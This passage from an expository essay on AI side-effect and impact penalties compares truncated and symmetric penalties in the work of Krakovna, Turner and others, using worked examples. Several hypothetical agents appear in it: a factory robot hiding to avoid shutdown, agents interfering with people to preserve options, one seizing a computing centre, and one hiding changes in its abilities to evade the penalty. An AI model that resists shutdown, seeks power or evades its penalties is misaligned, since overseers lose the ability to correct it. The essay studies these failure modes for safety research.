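Turner's general answer to the objection that the penalty cripples the agent was to allow the agent more impact. His 2018 method divided the penalty by a number N. The designer would start with a small N, which allows almost no impact, and raise it until the agent completed the task. He argued that the first successful plan would then have only as much impact as the task needed. Raising N has the same effect as lowering β. On AXRP, Krakovna gave much the same advice for impact penalties in general. She suggested starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent starts to act, but warned that a designer who reduces it in large steps might skip the values at which the agent is both useful and careful.

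In the motorway example without rollouts, the budget is a poor remedy. If a crash would remove 20 per cent of states, the agent drives only when β is below 12.5. Suppose the same agent, with the same β, has another job in which doing nothing is safe, and a short cut would earn it 4 extra points but permanently remove 10 per cent of states. At β = 100, the penalty for the short cut is 10 and the agent avoids it. At β = 12.5, the penalty is 1.25 and the agent takes it. With a symmetric penalty, the designer cannot reduce the penalty for preventing losses without also reducing the penalty for causing them. A truncated penalty lets β stay at 100. Krakovna raised a similar concern when she asked whether a larger budget would also weaken the deterrent against resisting shutdown.

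For the car, Turner suggested that the agent could build a self-driving car and start it with a single action instead of driving the car itself. A no-op would then no longer cause a crash, so the agent would not have to prevent one at every step. This fitted his view that an impact measure should rule out plans with too much impact but leave some acceptable way to reach the goal, even if it isn't the first one people would think of.

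Krakovna called the idea clever and gave several reasons for doubting it:

- Treating the whole journey as one action makes the penalty much coarser. That makes it harder for a learning agent to work out which of its choices led to the penalty.
- The designer would in effect be measuring inaction from the moment of launch. The agent would then incur penalties for the way other people reacted to the car, a problem that the stepwise baseline had reduced.
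- A designer may not know in advance when the agent will find itself in a situation where doing nothing is irreversible or otherwise bad.

Turner granted that his method was too harsh on ordinary driving, and he thought of a normal journey as one kind of action. He didn't think the coarser penalty was a serious problem, though he said it needed more thought. To deal with other people's reactions, he relied on intent verification, another part of his 2018 design, which was meant to block actions chosen to get around the penalty. He admitted that it was uncomfortable to keep using one part of a design to fix problems with another.

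Filan worried instead that an agent that could always delegate might build a successor to carry out its plan and then do nothing itself. People would find the successor harder to interrupt than the original agent. He also wanted some assurance that whenever the method forbade a harmless plan, an acceptable substitute would exist. Turner argued that there was one in the motorway case, but that doesn't show there will always be one.

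Turner answered Krakovna's point about unforeseen situations by proposing to use the agent where inaction is safe, such as in a laboratory. He suspected that designers could adjust any particular environment until the default was acceptable. This is a reasonable answer for the question-answering system he had in mind, but Krakovna's objection still applies to an agent that works among moving vehicles, fires or sick patients, where someone has to keep acting to prevent harm.

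### The coffee in the car

A truncated penalty has its own weakness when the default is bad, because it does not cover damage to things that the default would have destroyed anyway. If a car would otherwise have crashed, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee, tearing the seats or ruining luggage in it. The agent can therefore do more damage without penalty when the default is worse.

A symmetric penalty gives the agent a reason to spill the coffee, even though it counts every change. Using the motorway figures again, without rollouts, suppose that a crash would remove 2 per cent of states. Suppose also that a stain is permanent and removes 1 per cent, all of which the crash would remove too.

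| What the agent does | Gain over the crash, per step | Symmetric penalty for the trip | Truncated penalty for the trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drives with clean seats | 2% | 40 | 0 |
| Spills the coffee at the first step and drives on | 1% | 20 | 0 |

The stain brings the car closer to its wrecked baseline, so every remaining step counts as a smaller gain. Spilling the coffee at the start reduces the total penalty by 20, so the agent would do it deliberately if it lost less than 20 points of reward by doing so. A truncated penalty fails to discourage the damage, but a symmetric one encourages it, because the penalty for preventing a large loss falls if the agent lets part of that loss happen.

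Both functions go wrong here because the baseline is a crash. Krakovna and her colleagues suggested that a better default would be a fail-safe policy that keeps the car smoothly on the road. Staying on the road would then match the baseline and incur no penalty under either function. Spilling the coffee would count as a 1 per cent loss, and with β = 100 and the stepwise baseline, either penalty would be 1. The choice between truncated and symmetric penalties would then make no difference in the car example.

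The drawback, they said, is that a fail-safe policy depends on the task. Following the road is a sensible default for a car but doesn't apply to a kitchen robot. For the vase on the conveyor belt, the corresponding baseline would be one in which the vase survives, so the designer would have to decide beforehand that it should. Krakovna has said that specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures are generally meant to avoid.

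## Deriving the loss-only penalty from possible future tasks

Krakovna's examples suggest that penalizing gains leads to bad choices, but they don't explain why the penalty for a gain should be exactly zero. She told AXRP that relative reachability had appealed to her intuitively but was "a bit ad hoc". In 2020 she and her colleagues tried to give it a foundation in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same surroundings. A broken vase matters if somebody may later ask the agent to put flowers in it, but not if nobody will use the room again.

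### Why rewarding reachability leads to interference

Krakovna and colleagues model this as two successive tasks. The agent knows the current task but not the next one, which will start from whatever state the agent leaves behind. The next task is to reach some goal state g, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. An agent in state s that needs n steps to reach g earns γⁿ, which is the discounted reachability R(s; g). The average of R(s; g) over all goals is the average reachability A(s).

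A designer could add A(s), scaled by β, to the agent's reward. This would deter the agent from breaking the vase, because breaking it would make many later tasks impossible. It would also reward every gain in reachability, including the gain from keeping open an option that someone else was about to close.

The paper demonstrates the problem in a world with two states, which could stand for sushi on a belt (x₀) and sushi that a person has eaten (x₁). If the agent does nothing, the world moves from x₀ to x₁ and can never return. The agent can also act to keep the world in x₀. Let F₀ and F₁ be the probabilities that the next task has x₀ or x₁ as its goal. From x₀ the agent can reach both states, with x₁ one step away, so its average reachability is F₀ + γF₁. From x₁ it can reach only x₁, so the average is F₁. Keeping the sushi from the person therefore earns more whenever

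F₀ > (1 − γ)F₁

With γ = 0.9, the agent interferes unless x₁ is at least ten times as likely to be the goal as x₀. If the two goals are equally likely, it interferes for every γ above zero.

Krakovna and colleagues use this reasoning to define interference formally. They set the reward for the current task to zero, so the agent receives only the extra reward for future tasks. If any policy then earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, the extra reward creates an incentive to interfere. In their sushi gridworld, an agent with the plain future-task reward interfered once per episode on average, although this meant taking a longer route to its goal. In a note to the AXRP interview, Krakovna added the more serious example that an agent with this incentive might try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options.

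### Credit only for tasks the baseline allows

To fix this, the agent gets credit only for tasks that it could also have done from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that has done nothing since the start and is now in the baseline state s′. Both agents set out for the same goal g, and the real agent earns its reward only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the reward is γ^max(n, n′). If the person has eaten the sushi in the baseline, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs the sushi, so n′ is infinite and the reward is zero, whether or not the real agent has saved the sushi.

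In a deterministic world, the average reward over all goals can be rewritten as follows:

V(s, s′) = average of γ^max(n, n′)

= average of min(γⁿ, γ^n′)

= average of min(R(s; g), R(s′; g))

= average of [R(s′; g) − max(R(s′; g) − R(s; g), 0)]

= A(s′) − average of max(R(s′; g) − R(s; g), 0)

The second line holds because γ is less than 1, so the larger exponent gives the smaller number. The third line replaces each power of γ with the reachability it equals. The fourth rewrites the smaller of two numbers a and b as b − max(b − a, 0), which equals a if a is smaller and b otherwise. In the last line, averaging the first term gives the average reachability from the baseline, and the other term is relative reachability, the truncated penalty.

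The agent cannot change A(s′) if the baseline is inaction from the start, because its actions do not affect what would have happened without it. To maximize V, it must therefore minimize the truncated penalty.

The waiting rule also removes the incentive to interfere. Since max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, the agent's reward for any goal is at most γ^n′. Following the baseline policy gives exactly that reward for every goal at every step, so no other policy can do better when the current task gives no reward.

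We can check this with the rescue of vase 1 in the two-vase world. Both vases are intact in the agent's state, vase 1 is broken in the baseline, and γ = 0.8.

| Goal | Agent's steps | Reference agent's steps | Reward without waiting | Reward with waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both vases intact | 0 | Never arrives | 1 | 0 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 1 | Never arrives | 0.8 | 0 |
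| Both vases broken | 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Average | | | 0.81 | 0.36 |

If the agent had let vase 1 break, it would have earned 0.45 under either rule. Without waiting, the rescue raises this to 0.81, a bonus that the agent would pursue whatever its task was. With waiting, the rescue lowers it from 0.45 to 0.36. This reduction of 0.09 equals the truncated penalty for this case, as the derivation requires.

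The formula treats this rescue the same as taking away somebody's sushi, since both preserve a state that would otherwise have become unreachable, and it gives no credit for either. If the designer wants the vase saved, they have to include that in the reward for the current task.

Comparing the agents one goal at a time also prevents the compensated destruction described earlier, which a cap on the agent's average reachability would still allow.

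Rohin Shah wrote in his *Alignment Newsletter* that it was encouraging that the new formalization gave similar results to earlier ones, and Krakovna told AXRP that she also found the agreement reassuring. But the agreement is only modest support for the formula, because she and her colleagues added the reference agent to remove an incentive that relative reachability with an inaction baseline had already avoided.

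The derivation changes how the penalty accumulates. Krakovna and colleagues treat 1 − γ as the probability that the current task ends at each step. They multiply the future-task reward by this probability at each step before the end, and by 1 at the end. With these weights, a permanent loss L at the start adds up to a discounted penalty of βL, however long the task takes. If the designer instead subtracts βL at every step, as in the earlier penalty with an inaction baseline, the discounted total at γ = 0.9 is about 6.9βL for a task that ends after ten steps and 8.9βL for one that ends after twenty. This gives the agent an extra reason to finish quickly that is unrelated to side effects.

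The paper's experiments agree with the derivation on interference. With the reference agent included, the agent left the sushi alone. Including the reference agent also reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode when a small neural network estimated the future-task rewards. In the paper's other gridworlds, which tested for ordinary side effects, the agent caused the same number of side effects with and without the reference agent. Nothing in those worlds changes unless the agent acts, so the reference agent had little to filter out. The experiments did not include a symmetric penalty, so the results support ignoring gains over rewarding them but provide no evidence about penalizing them.

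### Unequal goals, chance and the stepwise baseline

The assumption that all goals are equally likely affects the weights in the penalty but not the truncation. If some goals are more likely than others, the same steps give a weighted average of losses. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2019 that such weights could be learned from human feedback. In the extreme case where the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the plain future-task reward becomes a reward for reversibility, which produces the "what the hell effect" described earlier.

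The derivation also assumes that each task consists of reaching a single state. Krakovna and colleagues expected such tasks to cover many that are more complex. For instance, an agent that avoids breaking two vases can also do a task that needs both. For tasks with graded rewards, a designer could still cap the agent's attainable utility at its baseline value, and the same algebra would give a truncated penalty. But the designer would have to impose that cap directly, because these tasks might have no moment of arrival at which one agent could wait for the other.

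Randomness causes further problems. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase with probability 0.1. Suppose a later task is to reach a state in which the vase is intact, and delays do not affect the reward. If the agent and the reference agent both do nothing in independent runs, each has an intact vase with probability 0.9. Both do with probability 0.81, which is the agent's expected reward. If the agent blocks the visitor, its own probability rises to 1 and its expected reward rises to 0.9, so it again has an incentive to interfere, despite the reference agent. The derivation also fails, because it requires the expected reward to equal the smaller of the two agents' probabilities. When both do nothing, that is 0.9, but the expected reward is 0.81.

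Krakovna and colleagues wanted the agent to leave the visitor alone if the visitor was going to come, and to leave the vase alone if not. They suggested fixing the random seed, the number that determines every chance event in a simulation, so that both agents face the same visitor. The expected reward is then 0.9 whether the agent does nothing or blocks the visitor, and zero if it breaks the vase itself. This works in a simulator, but they did not know how to do it elsewhere, and Krakovna still described the problem as open in the AXRP interview.

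The derivation also fails with the stepwise baseline, even in a deterministic world. This baseline starts from the agent's previous state, so the agent can influence A(s′). When the agent rescues vase 1 in the example above, its future-task value is 0.36 instead of 0.45 at that step. From the next step onwards, the baseline includes the rescued vase, and the value is 0.81 instead of 0.45. The agent soon recovers the small initial loss, so it has a reason to interfere. A designer can avoid this by dropping A(s′) and keeping only the truncated penalty, but the reward for future tasks then no longer justifies the formula. The derivation therefore supports truncation together with the baseline of inaction from the start, which Krakovna had come to prefer by then.

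### What the derivation assumes about the agent

A symmetric penalty can also satisfy the ban on interference. In a deterministic world with the inaction baseline, a symmetric penalty is zero when the agent does nothing and never negative otherwise, so doing nothing is still optimal when there is no task. Filan pointed out on AXRP that the definition of interference identifies the best policy when there is no task but doesn't specify how to rank the others. Krakovna agreed that this mattered and said she had no good answer.

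An agent that can reach more states does no worse at any later task, so a model based on the value of future tasks gives no reason for the symmetric penalty to penalize gains in reachability. Rewarding gains would encourage interference. The remaining option is to ignore them, as truncation does.

A similar model without the ban on interference leads to a different penalty. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that does not know its true reward function until a person reveals it. They prove that the best policy balances the average reward expected before that moment against the agent's power when it comes. If the person has a fixed probability p of revealing the reward function at each step, the agent can find an optimal policy by maximizing

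r̄(s) − [p/(1 − p)] · average of [V_r(s′) − V_r(s)]

Here r̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and the other average uses the same weights. The penalty is signed because the bracketed difference keeps its sign. Turner and colleagues regard the 2020 model as approximately a special case of theirs, in which each possible reward function rewards reaching one state. They did not derive truncation or the absolute value from their model, and they called the choice among the three functions "more of an art than a science".

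Some jobs call for an agent that seeks gains. One of their examples is a driver without a passenger who moves to a place close to many likely customers. With a baseline of staying parked, the waiting rule would give the driver no credit for shortening those trips, so the driver's current task would have to include moving to a better spot. In the signed version, the incentive to move comes from uncertainty about the next customer.

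Both models assume that the agent will cooperate when the new task arrives. Krakovna and colleagues calculate the value of each future task as if the agent would take the best route to that task's goal. In the 2022 model, the agent's actions don't affect when the person reveals the reward function, so the agent can't prevent it. Turner and colleagues warned that a real agent might use its power to prevent correction and keep pursuing its current objective.

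This assumption makes it safe to ignore gains. Suppose an agent acquires a key to every room in a building while doing an errand, without taking anybody else's key or putting any state further out of its own reach. The truncated penalty is zero. The keys can only help if the agent then accepts whatever task people give it. But if it keeps pursuing the errand after they tell it to stop, the keys make it harder to keep out of any room. The derivation offers no protection in that case, because it treats everything the agent can reach as available to the people it works for. The argument from power starts from doubts about that assumption.

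## The case for counting gains as well

Turner's case for the symmetric penalty starts from the designer's mistakes. Put together from what he wrote and said between 2018 and 2021, it has five steps:

1. The reward function that a designer gives an agent will often be wrong in some way.
2. People must therefore be able to correct the agent, or switch it off, when they see the mistake.
3. Gathering resources, improving itself and avoiding shutdown make an agent better able to achieve almost any goal, including a wrong one, and they make it harder to correct.
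4. A truncated penalty is zero for all of these, as long as the agent loses no abilities of its own in the process.
5. An agent with a truncated penalty is therefore free to put itself beyond correction.

Turner and colleagues describe the first two steps as a game with many rounds. The designers supply a reward function and correct it after each round, and in each round the agent follows the best policy for the current version. The agent should score well on the correct reward function over the whole game. So far this supports penalizing losses, as the model of future tasks does, because damage in an early round can make a later correction useless.

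Turner and his co-authors acknowledged that penalizing gains looks odd at first, since nobody minds if an agent becomes better at the right task. They answered that people must also remain able to correct the agent. Suppose a factory robot predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing. It earns no reward while it is off, so it hides in the factory. Compared with being off, hiding raises its attainable utility for almost every auxiliary reward function.

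Suppose the robot's attainable utility averages 0.5 while it is running and 0 once it is off, and hiding would let it earn another 10 points from its task. With β = 100 and the gain counted once, the symmetric penalty for hiding is 50, so the robot accepts shutdown. The truncated penalty is zero however large β is, so the robot hides.

If the robot switches itself off when nobody was going to switch it off, it loses 0.5 and both penalties are 50. The symmetric penalty therefore discourages the robot both from avoiding shutdown and from causing it, as Turner and his co-authors wanted.

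This protection depends on the baseline. Suppose people decide to switch the robot off because of something it has done. With the stepwise baseline, their decision becomes part of what happens by default, and hiding counts as a gain. With a baseline of inaction from the start, the robot has done nothing to alarm anyone and is still running. Being off then counts as a loss, so either penalty gives the robot an extra reason to hide. *Towards a New Impact Measure* raised a similar worry about relative reachability, because an agent that is off can't reach any of the states it could reach at the start. A designer who adopts Krakovna's preferred baseline can't restore the protection just by making the penalty symmetric.

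### Options used up and power gained

Turner's 2018 division of impact into opportunity cost and instrumental convergence, described above, treats each action as a commitment to some part of the range of possible outcomes. Opportunity cost shrinks the part the agent can still reach, and instrumental convergence enlarges it. For example, improving an algorithm for one narrow job changes an agent's other abilities little, whereas inventing a powerful general-purpose algorithm helps with nearly every goal. A truncated penalty covers only opportunity cost.

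Turner also proved that if an action changes how well the agent could do by its own utility function, it also changes how well the agent could do by at least one other. He called this theorem "no free attainable utility". The utility functions in it score whole histories of actions and observations. If an action raises the best score the agent can expect, some high-scoring history must have become more likely. Any other utility function that gives this history a high score then has a higher attainable value too.

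If the symmetric penalty covers every computable utility function, it therefore can't be zero for an action that helps the agent with its own goal. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for a truncated penalty, because the other utility function may only have gone up. It also doesn't establish how large the change is, and a designer with a short list of auxiliary reward functions may miss it.

Turner had only an informal argument about self-improvement. An improvement that helps with the current task must make the agent more capable at some step, and the penalty can count the gain at that step. He expected the agent to make only the small, specialized improvements that its task required, but he listed the lack of a formal treatment among the method's flaws.

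Resources can also pass from people to the agent. If a robot takes the only key to a storeroom from an employee, the employee loses access and the robot gains it. Both penalties measure only the robot's abilities, so neither counts the employee's loss. The symmetric penalty still penalizes the theft because it counts the robot's gain.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner told AXRP that power-seeking was a large part of his explanation for why an agent with a slightly wrong goal could cause a fatal outcome rather than a slightly bad one. He had turned this idea into the catastrophic convergence conjecture in 2020. The conjecture is that when a goal conflicts with what people want, the best policy for that goal tends to be catastrophic because of the incentive to gain power. He defined a catastrophe as an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want.

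The conjecture rests on two claims: that people can still do reasonably well in the long run if they keep control over the future, and that, realistically, an agent would take that control from them only to gain power for its own goal. Turner illustrated the second claim with two agents that each want to drink as much coffee as possible. They have the same reward function, but they compete because each wants the coffee for itself. Agents with quite different goals can also conflict if they need the same resources.

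Turner allowed for exceptions. An agent might value harm for its own sake, or it might mismanage a power grid and set off a nuclear war by accident. Some wrong goals are harmless, such as one for which doing nothing is always best.

If the conjecture is true, a designer could prevent most catastrophes by removing the incentive to gain power, without first working out what people value. That would be a much stronger reason to penalize gains than any example about a single off-switch. But Turner gave the conjecture a probability of 70 per cent. If it was true, he thought there was an 85 per cent chance that an ideal version of his penalty would prevent catastrophe. Together these imply a probability of at least 60 per cent that the ideal version would work. He thought there was only a 25 per cent chance that a simple formula exists that would avoid catastrophe.

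The conjecture's wording also leaves a logical gap. One reader compared it to saying that people teleported to the moon tend to die because they lack oxygen, which doesn't mean they would live if they had it. Similarly, an agent that no longer gained power might still cause a catastrophe in another way. To justify the penalty, Turner needs the stronger claim that the best policy would not be catastrophic without the incentive to seek power.

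### Whether most goals favour power

The third step of the argument is that power helps with almost any goal. Turner and four co-authors proved a version of this in 2021. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that their theorem covers most reward functions, not all, and requires certain symmetries in the environment.

In a small example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three places where it could stay for good. Each of these four final states has a different reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the possible ways to assign the four rewards, so an agent that cares mainly about the distant future avoids shutdown in the other three quarters.

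More power isn't always worth having, though. On AXRP, Turner described an agent that can teleport to every place on Earth except one. It could use a step to upgrade its teleporter so that it reaches the last place too, but for most goals it would do better to go straight to its destination.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems don't show that AI systems will disempower humanity. He distinguishes what would help an agent from what it would pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also doubts that counting reward functions shows how likely an agent is to have one of them. There are many ways to harm an old woman crossing the road and few to help her, but a decent person who helps her isn't just lucky to have the right preferences.

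In another objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, perhaps harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for more reward functions than going anywhere else. One could then keep agents out of trouble just by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all those states as much the same, the number of states is little evidence of whether it would avoid shutdown.

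Dreamland is also a problem for the penalty. If all states have equal weight, keeping access to thousands of trivial variations could count as a larger gain than taking control of a factory.

Other recent work also limits what the third step can show. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the usual argument needs substantial extra assumptions to show that agents would resist shutdown to a catastrophic degree. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the idea that power is useful for most goals. It notes that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, but concludes that the idea should predict behaviour better when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power.

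Despite these objections, there is still a case for penalizing gains, because a designer may want to guard against an outcome that is merely possible. But the objections affect whether this protection is worth the useful work the agent will decline to do. Krakovna had argued that too much useful work would be lost, but her argument didn't depend on power-seeking being unlikely. According to *The Veto Variable*, she and Kramar extended the analysis in 2023 from optimal policies to goals that an agent learns in training. They argued that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

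The argument could also fail at the fourth step if the agent loses some of its options by taking power. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might have this effect, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. A truncated penalty would then count part of the takeover as a loss. The size of that loss would depend on whether the designer's list of aims included any that needed people's cooperation.

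### A supervisor's command or an obstacle

Krakovna objected in 2018 that people don't always want an agent to accept being stopped. Turner's example of an agent that can disable its off-switch is ambiguous. The agent should leave the switch alone if it represents a supervisor's command, but should disable it and continue its task if it is just an obstacle in the environment. A penalty on gains discourages disabling the switch in both cases.

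Suppose a gate is about to close in front of a delivery robot and put half of all states out of its reach. Either a supervisor is closing the gate to stop the robot, or a faulty timer is. In both cases, the robot gains the same half of all states if it holds the gate open, so the symmetric penalty is β/2 and the truncated penalty is zero. No value of β and no other function of these changes can distinguish the two cases, because the changes are identical. As Krakovna said, the agent needs more information about where the obstacle came from.

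Turner again replied that the designer could allow the agent more impact. He also didn't think designers should make their own job harder by requiring the agent to draw such a complicated distinction. He thought that removing the incentive to survive was extremely important and would make agents much easier to handle.

He also argued that allowing an agent more impact to overcome an obstacle in a simulation need not weaken the deterrent against resisting a real shutdown. The designer would set the scale of the penalty using a small movement inside the simulation. If the agent later realized that it was in a simulation, avoiding a real shutdown would change its abilities far more than overcoming the simulated obstacle had, so the penalty would be massive on this scale.

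This reply works when real shutdowns affect the agent much more than obstacles do. It doesn't help with the gate, where the command and the obstacle affect the agent equally. A designer who can't supply the missing information has to choose between an agent that gives way to faulty timers and one that pushes past supervisors. Turner preferred the first, while Krakovna put more weight on keeping the agent capable and hoped that a specialized method could handle shutdown.

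By 2021, Turner was less sure of his own treatment of the problem. He told AXRP that the stepwise baseline was meant to account for people's reactions to the agent, but it can't distinguish a person correcting the agent from the wind blowing through an open door. Filan suggested marking some parts of the environment as agents whose choices deserve respect. Turner thought this might work for practical purposes, but expected it to get messy and leave loopholes.

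### Learning materials science

A reader asked Turner about an AI that is told to invent a better solar cell and begins by reading a materials science textbook. Does learning something useful count as a forbidden gain in power?

Turner answered that it depends on how much power the agent gains compared with other plans. The penalty is subtracted from the reward, so it doesn't rule out every gain, but the agent prefers plans that don't give it unnecessary power. In his example, an agent that makes paper clips reads a beginner's guide to making them and makes a few more.

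The table below applies this answer to three plans for inventing the solar cell. The figures are illustrative, and none of the plans involves a loss.

| Plan | Value of the resulting cell | Gain in ability | Value minus symmetric penalty (β = 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read one textbook | 8 | 0.02 | 7.6 |
| Master all of physics and chemistry | 9 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Take over a computing centre | 10 | 0.6 | −2 |

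The agent takes over the computing centre under a truncated penalty, because that plan produces the best cell and all three penalties are zero. With a symmetric penalty, it chooses the textbook for any β between about 5.6 and 400. A designer who starts with a very high β and lowers it will see the agent choose the textbook first, and can stop lowering β at that point.

Turner hoped that catastrophic plans need far more power than reasonable ones, perhaps ten times as much. If that is wrong for some task, lowering β gives little protection. Suppose only the computing centre would lead to a better cell. The agent would then do nothing until β fell below about 16.7, and the first plan it carried out would be the takeover.

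Another reader asked whether such an agent could compete with less restricted ones, since a great solar cell would make its owner richer and more powerful. Turner said the ideal version of his penalty doesn't directly count power gained by the user. He agreed that the agent wouldn't be competitive at many tasks, but expected it to manage more limited ones, such as construction work and perhaps answering questions. He also accepted that it couldn't secure humanity's future on its own, because that would take the kind of power the penalty discourages.

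### Power that the agent already had

The gains in the solar-cell table are hard to define. Attainable utility assumes that the agent will act as well as possible. If the textbook is on the shelf, the agent's best plans already include reading it. Without discounting, reading it therefore adds nothing to attainable utility, as with the key in the earlier example. The same is true of taking over the computing centre if the agent could do so whenever it liked.

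More generally, an agent that plans perfectly in a deterministic world never discovers that it can do better than it expected. In a world with chance events, it may have good or bad luck, but it can't expect good luck on average. Turner accepted this point when a reader raised it. In a sense, the agent had the power all along, and other people come to notice it. He still thought his formal definition of power was correct, but he became more pessimistic about finding a clean definition of gaining power.

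Discounting makes some of these gains visible, but less so for a patient agent, whose discount factor γ is close to 1. Suppose a takeover lasts 100 steps, nothing else changes, and some state gets steadily closer. With the stepwise baseline, the gains in that state's reachability add up to at most 1 − γ¹⁰⁰, which is 0.33 at γ = 0.996 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999.

Avoiding shutdown is different, because an agent that did nothing would be switched off and lose its abilities. The penalty then compares a working agent with one that is off, and the gain is large even for a patient agent. A symmetric penalty of this kind therefore discourages resistance to shutdown much more effectively than the slow accumulation of resources, although Turner's argument depends on its discouraging both.

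*Towards a New Impact Measure* avoided part of the difficulty by counting only what the agent could obtain within a fixed period after acting. An agent that already controls a computing centre can do more in that period than one that has to take it over first, but the difference shrinks as the period gets longer. A designer could instead compare the agent with a less capable planner, but this would ignore some of what the agent knows. Another option is to use a simpler proxy for power, which the agent might learn to exploit.

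### Facing a stronger optimizer

Turner had another reason for penalizing gains. He told Krakovna in 2018 that a measure that ignores them has to be just right, because the agent it restrains may become a vastly more powerful optimizer. A designer who penalizes only losses has to choose which aims to protect and how much weight to give each. A weak agent might never find a way to benefit from damage that the designer failed to penalize, but an agent with more knowledge and computing power can search much more thoroughly. Turner suspected that picking out only the bad side effects was as hard as specifying human values in full, though he acknowledged that an approximation might give reasonable results.

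This is a good reason to limit an agent's growth while the designer's list is incomplete, but it helps less if the agent is already very capable when it starts. The measure of gains can also be wrong. Turner described an agent that builds a device to control its own observations. The device hides any change in the agent's attainable utilities, and the agent then pursues its main goal without limit. An agent could also delay an effect until after the period the penalty covers. Turner proposed intent verification to block such tricks, but did not prove that it would.

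Even with a perfect measure, people would have to decide how much impact to allow. Turner said in 2018 that someone would eventually allow too much, and he explained on AXRP that competition between firms would push them to do so. If many developers choose separately, it may take only one reckless choice for this to happen.

In the same interview, he said that the penalty does little to stop an agent from manipulating people, unless manipulation is a way to gain power. He would not describe a sufficiently capable agent with this penalty as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. He also agreed with Filan that the method assumes some ability to correct the agent. Without that ability, the agent might keep doing a modest version of the wrong task indefinitely.

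## How attainable utility preservation chose, and how its author revised the choice

Turner designed attainable utility preservation (AUP) from the start to penalize both gains and losses in attainable utility, so that an agent would not benefit from resisting correction. In 2020, after making several other changes to the original formula, he proposed a version for highly capable agents that penalizes only gains.

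### The original formula

AUP compares actions. For a reward function r, the Q-value Q_r(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible for r:

Q_r(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V_r(next state)]

This is attainable utility with the first action fixed. Write ∅ for the no-op and Qᵢ for the Q-value under the i-th auxiliary reward function. Turner and colleagues defined

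PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and gave the agent the reward

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here R is the task reward, and λ has the same role as β in the earlier formulas. They suggested that a designer could loosely interpret λ as how wrong R might be.

Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary reward functions and is considering an action that wears out a machine but makes the robot harder to switch off. The figures are illustrative.

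| Auxiliary reward for | Q-value of the no-op | Q-value of the action | Absolute difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making widgets | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Keeping the floor clean | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Staying switched on | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 21 | 5 |

The robot's penalty is 5/20 of λ, or 0.25λ. A truncated function would count only the widgets, giving a penalty of 0.10λ, and an increases-only function would count only the last reward, giving 0.15λ.

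This scaling requires positive auxiliary rewards, and it makes the penalty depend on any constant added to them. If the designer adds 1 to every auxiliary reward at every step, with γ = 0.9, each Q-value rises by 10. The differences stay the same, but SCALE rises from 20 to 50 and the penalty falls to 0.10λ, although the robot's abilities haven't changed. Turner and colleagues also allowed the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead, which removes the problem because adding a constant leaves both penalties unchanged.

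### Relative reachability as a special case

This formula gives relative reachability if the designer uses one auxiliary reward function per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, replaces each absolute difference with max(Qᵢ(s, ∅) − Qᵢ(s, a), 0), and divides by the number of states instead of by SCALE. The 2018 form of the method also compares with inaction from the start rather than with a single no-op.

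Krakovna and colleagues added the condition that the agent can't reach the rewarded state again later in the same episode. Otherwise an agent that stayed there would collect 1 at every step, for a total of 10 at γ = 0.9, whereas reachability never exceeds 1. Turner and colleagues handled this in their experiments by limiting the Q-values to between 0 and 1. If the designer applies the limit at every step of the calculation, the Q-values match discounted reachability.

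Naiff and Goel point out that the older penalty for losing the ability to return to the baseline is similarly related to AUP. With the stepwise baseline, this penalty resembles AUP with a single auxiliary reward, except that the rewarded state changes from step to step.

However, no set of auxiliary rewards can produce the truncation, because an absolute difference counts gains and losses equally. The designer has to change the function separately.

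### How much the choice matters

When Turner first published his method in 2018, Krakovna wrote that its biggest difference from relative reachability was the penalty on gains. Turner strongly disagreed. He thought the more fundamental difference was that relative reachability needs a description of the world's states, a way of weighting them and a way of deciding which ones matter. His utility functions took only the agent's actions and observations as input, so he believed his method needed none of these.

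He later added that he had misunderstood her. She had meant the biggest difference in what the two methods were designed to achieve, and he didn't object to that description.

Krakovna and Turner still disagreed about whether the penalty had to depend on how states are described. Krakovna argued that an agent receives something like raw pixels, so its utilities and its model of the world have to use some higher-level description, and the choice of description affects the penalty. Turner answered that a utility function could return 1 if the agent remained active throughout, which requires no such description.

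He also gave an example where the two methods differ, in which an agent can paint part of a wall yellow but can't undo it. Painting the wall puts every state with the old colour out of reach, so relative reachability counts a large loss, although most people would hardly care. In a world with one such wall and one unmendable vase, painting the wall and breaking the vase each make half of all states unreachable. AUP penalizes painting the wall only if doing so changes what the agent could earn under some auxiliary reward.

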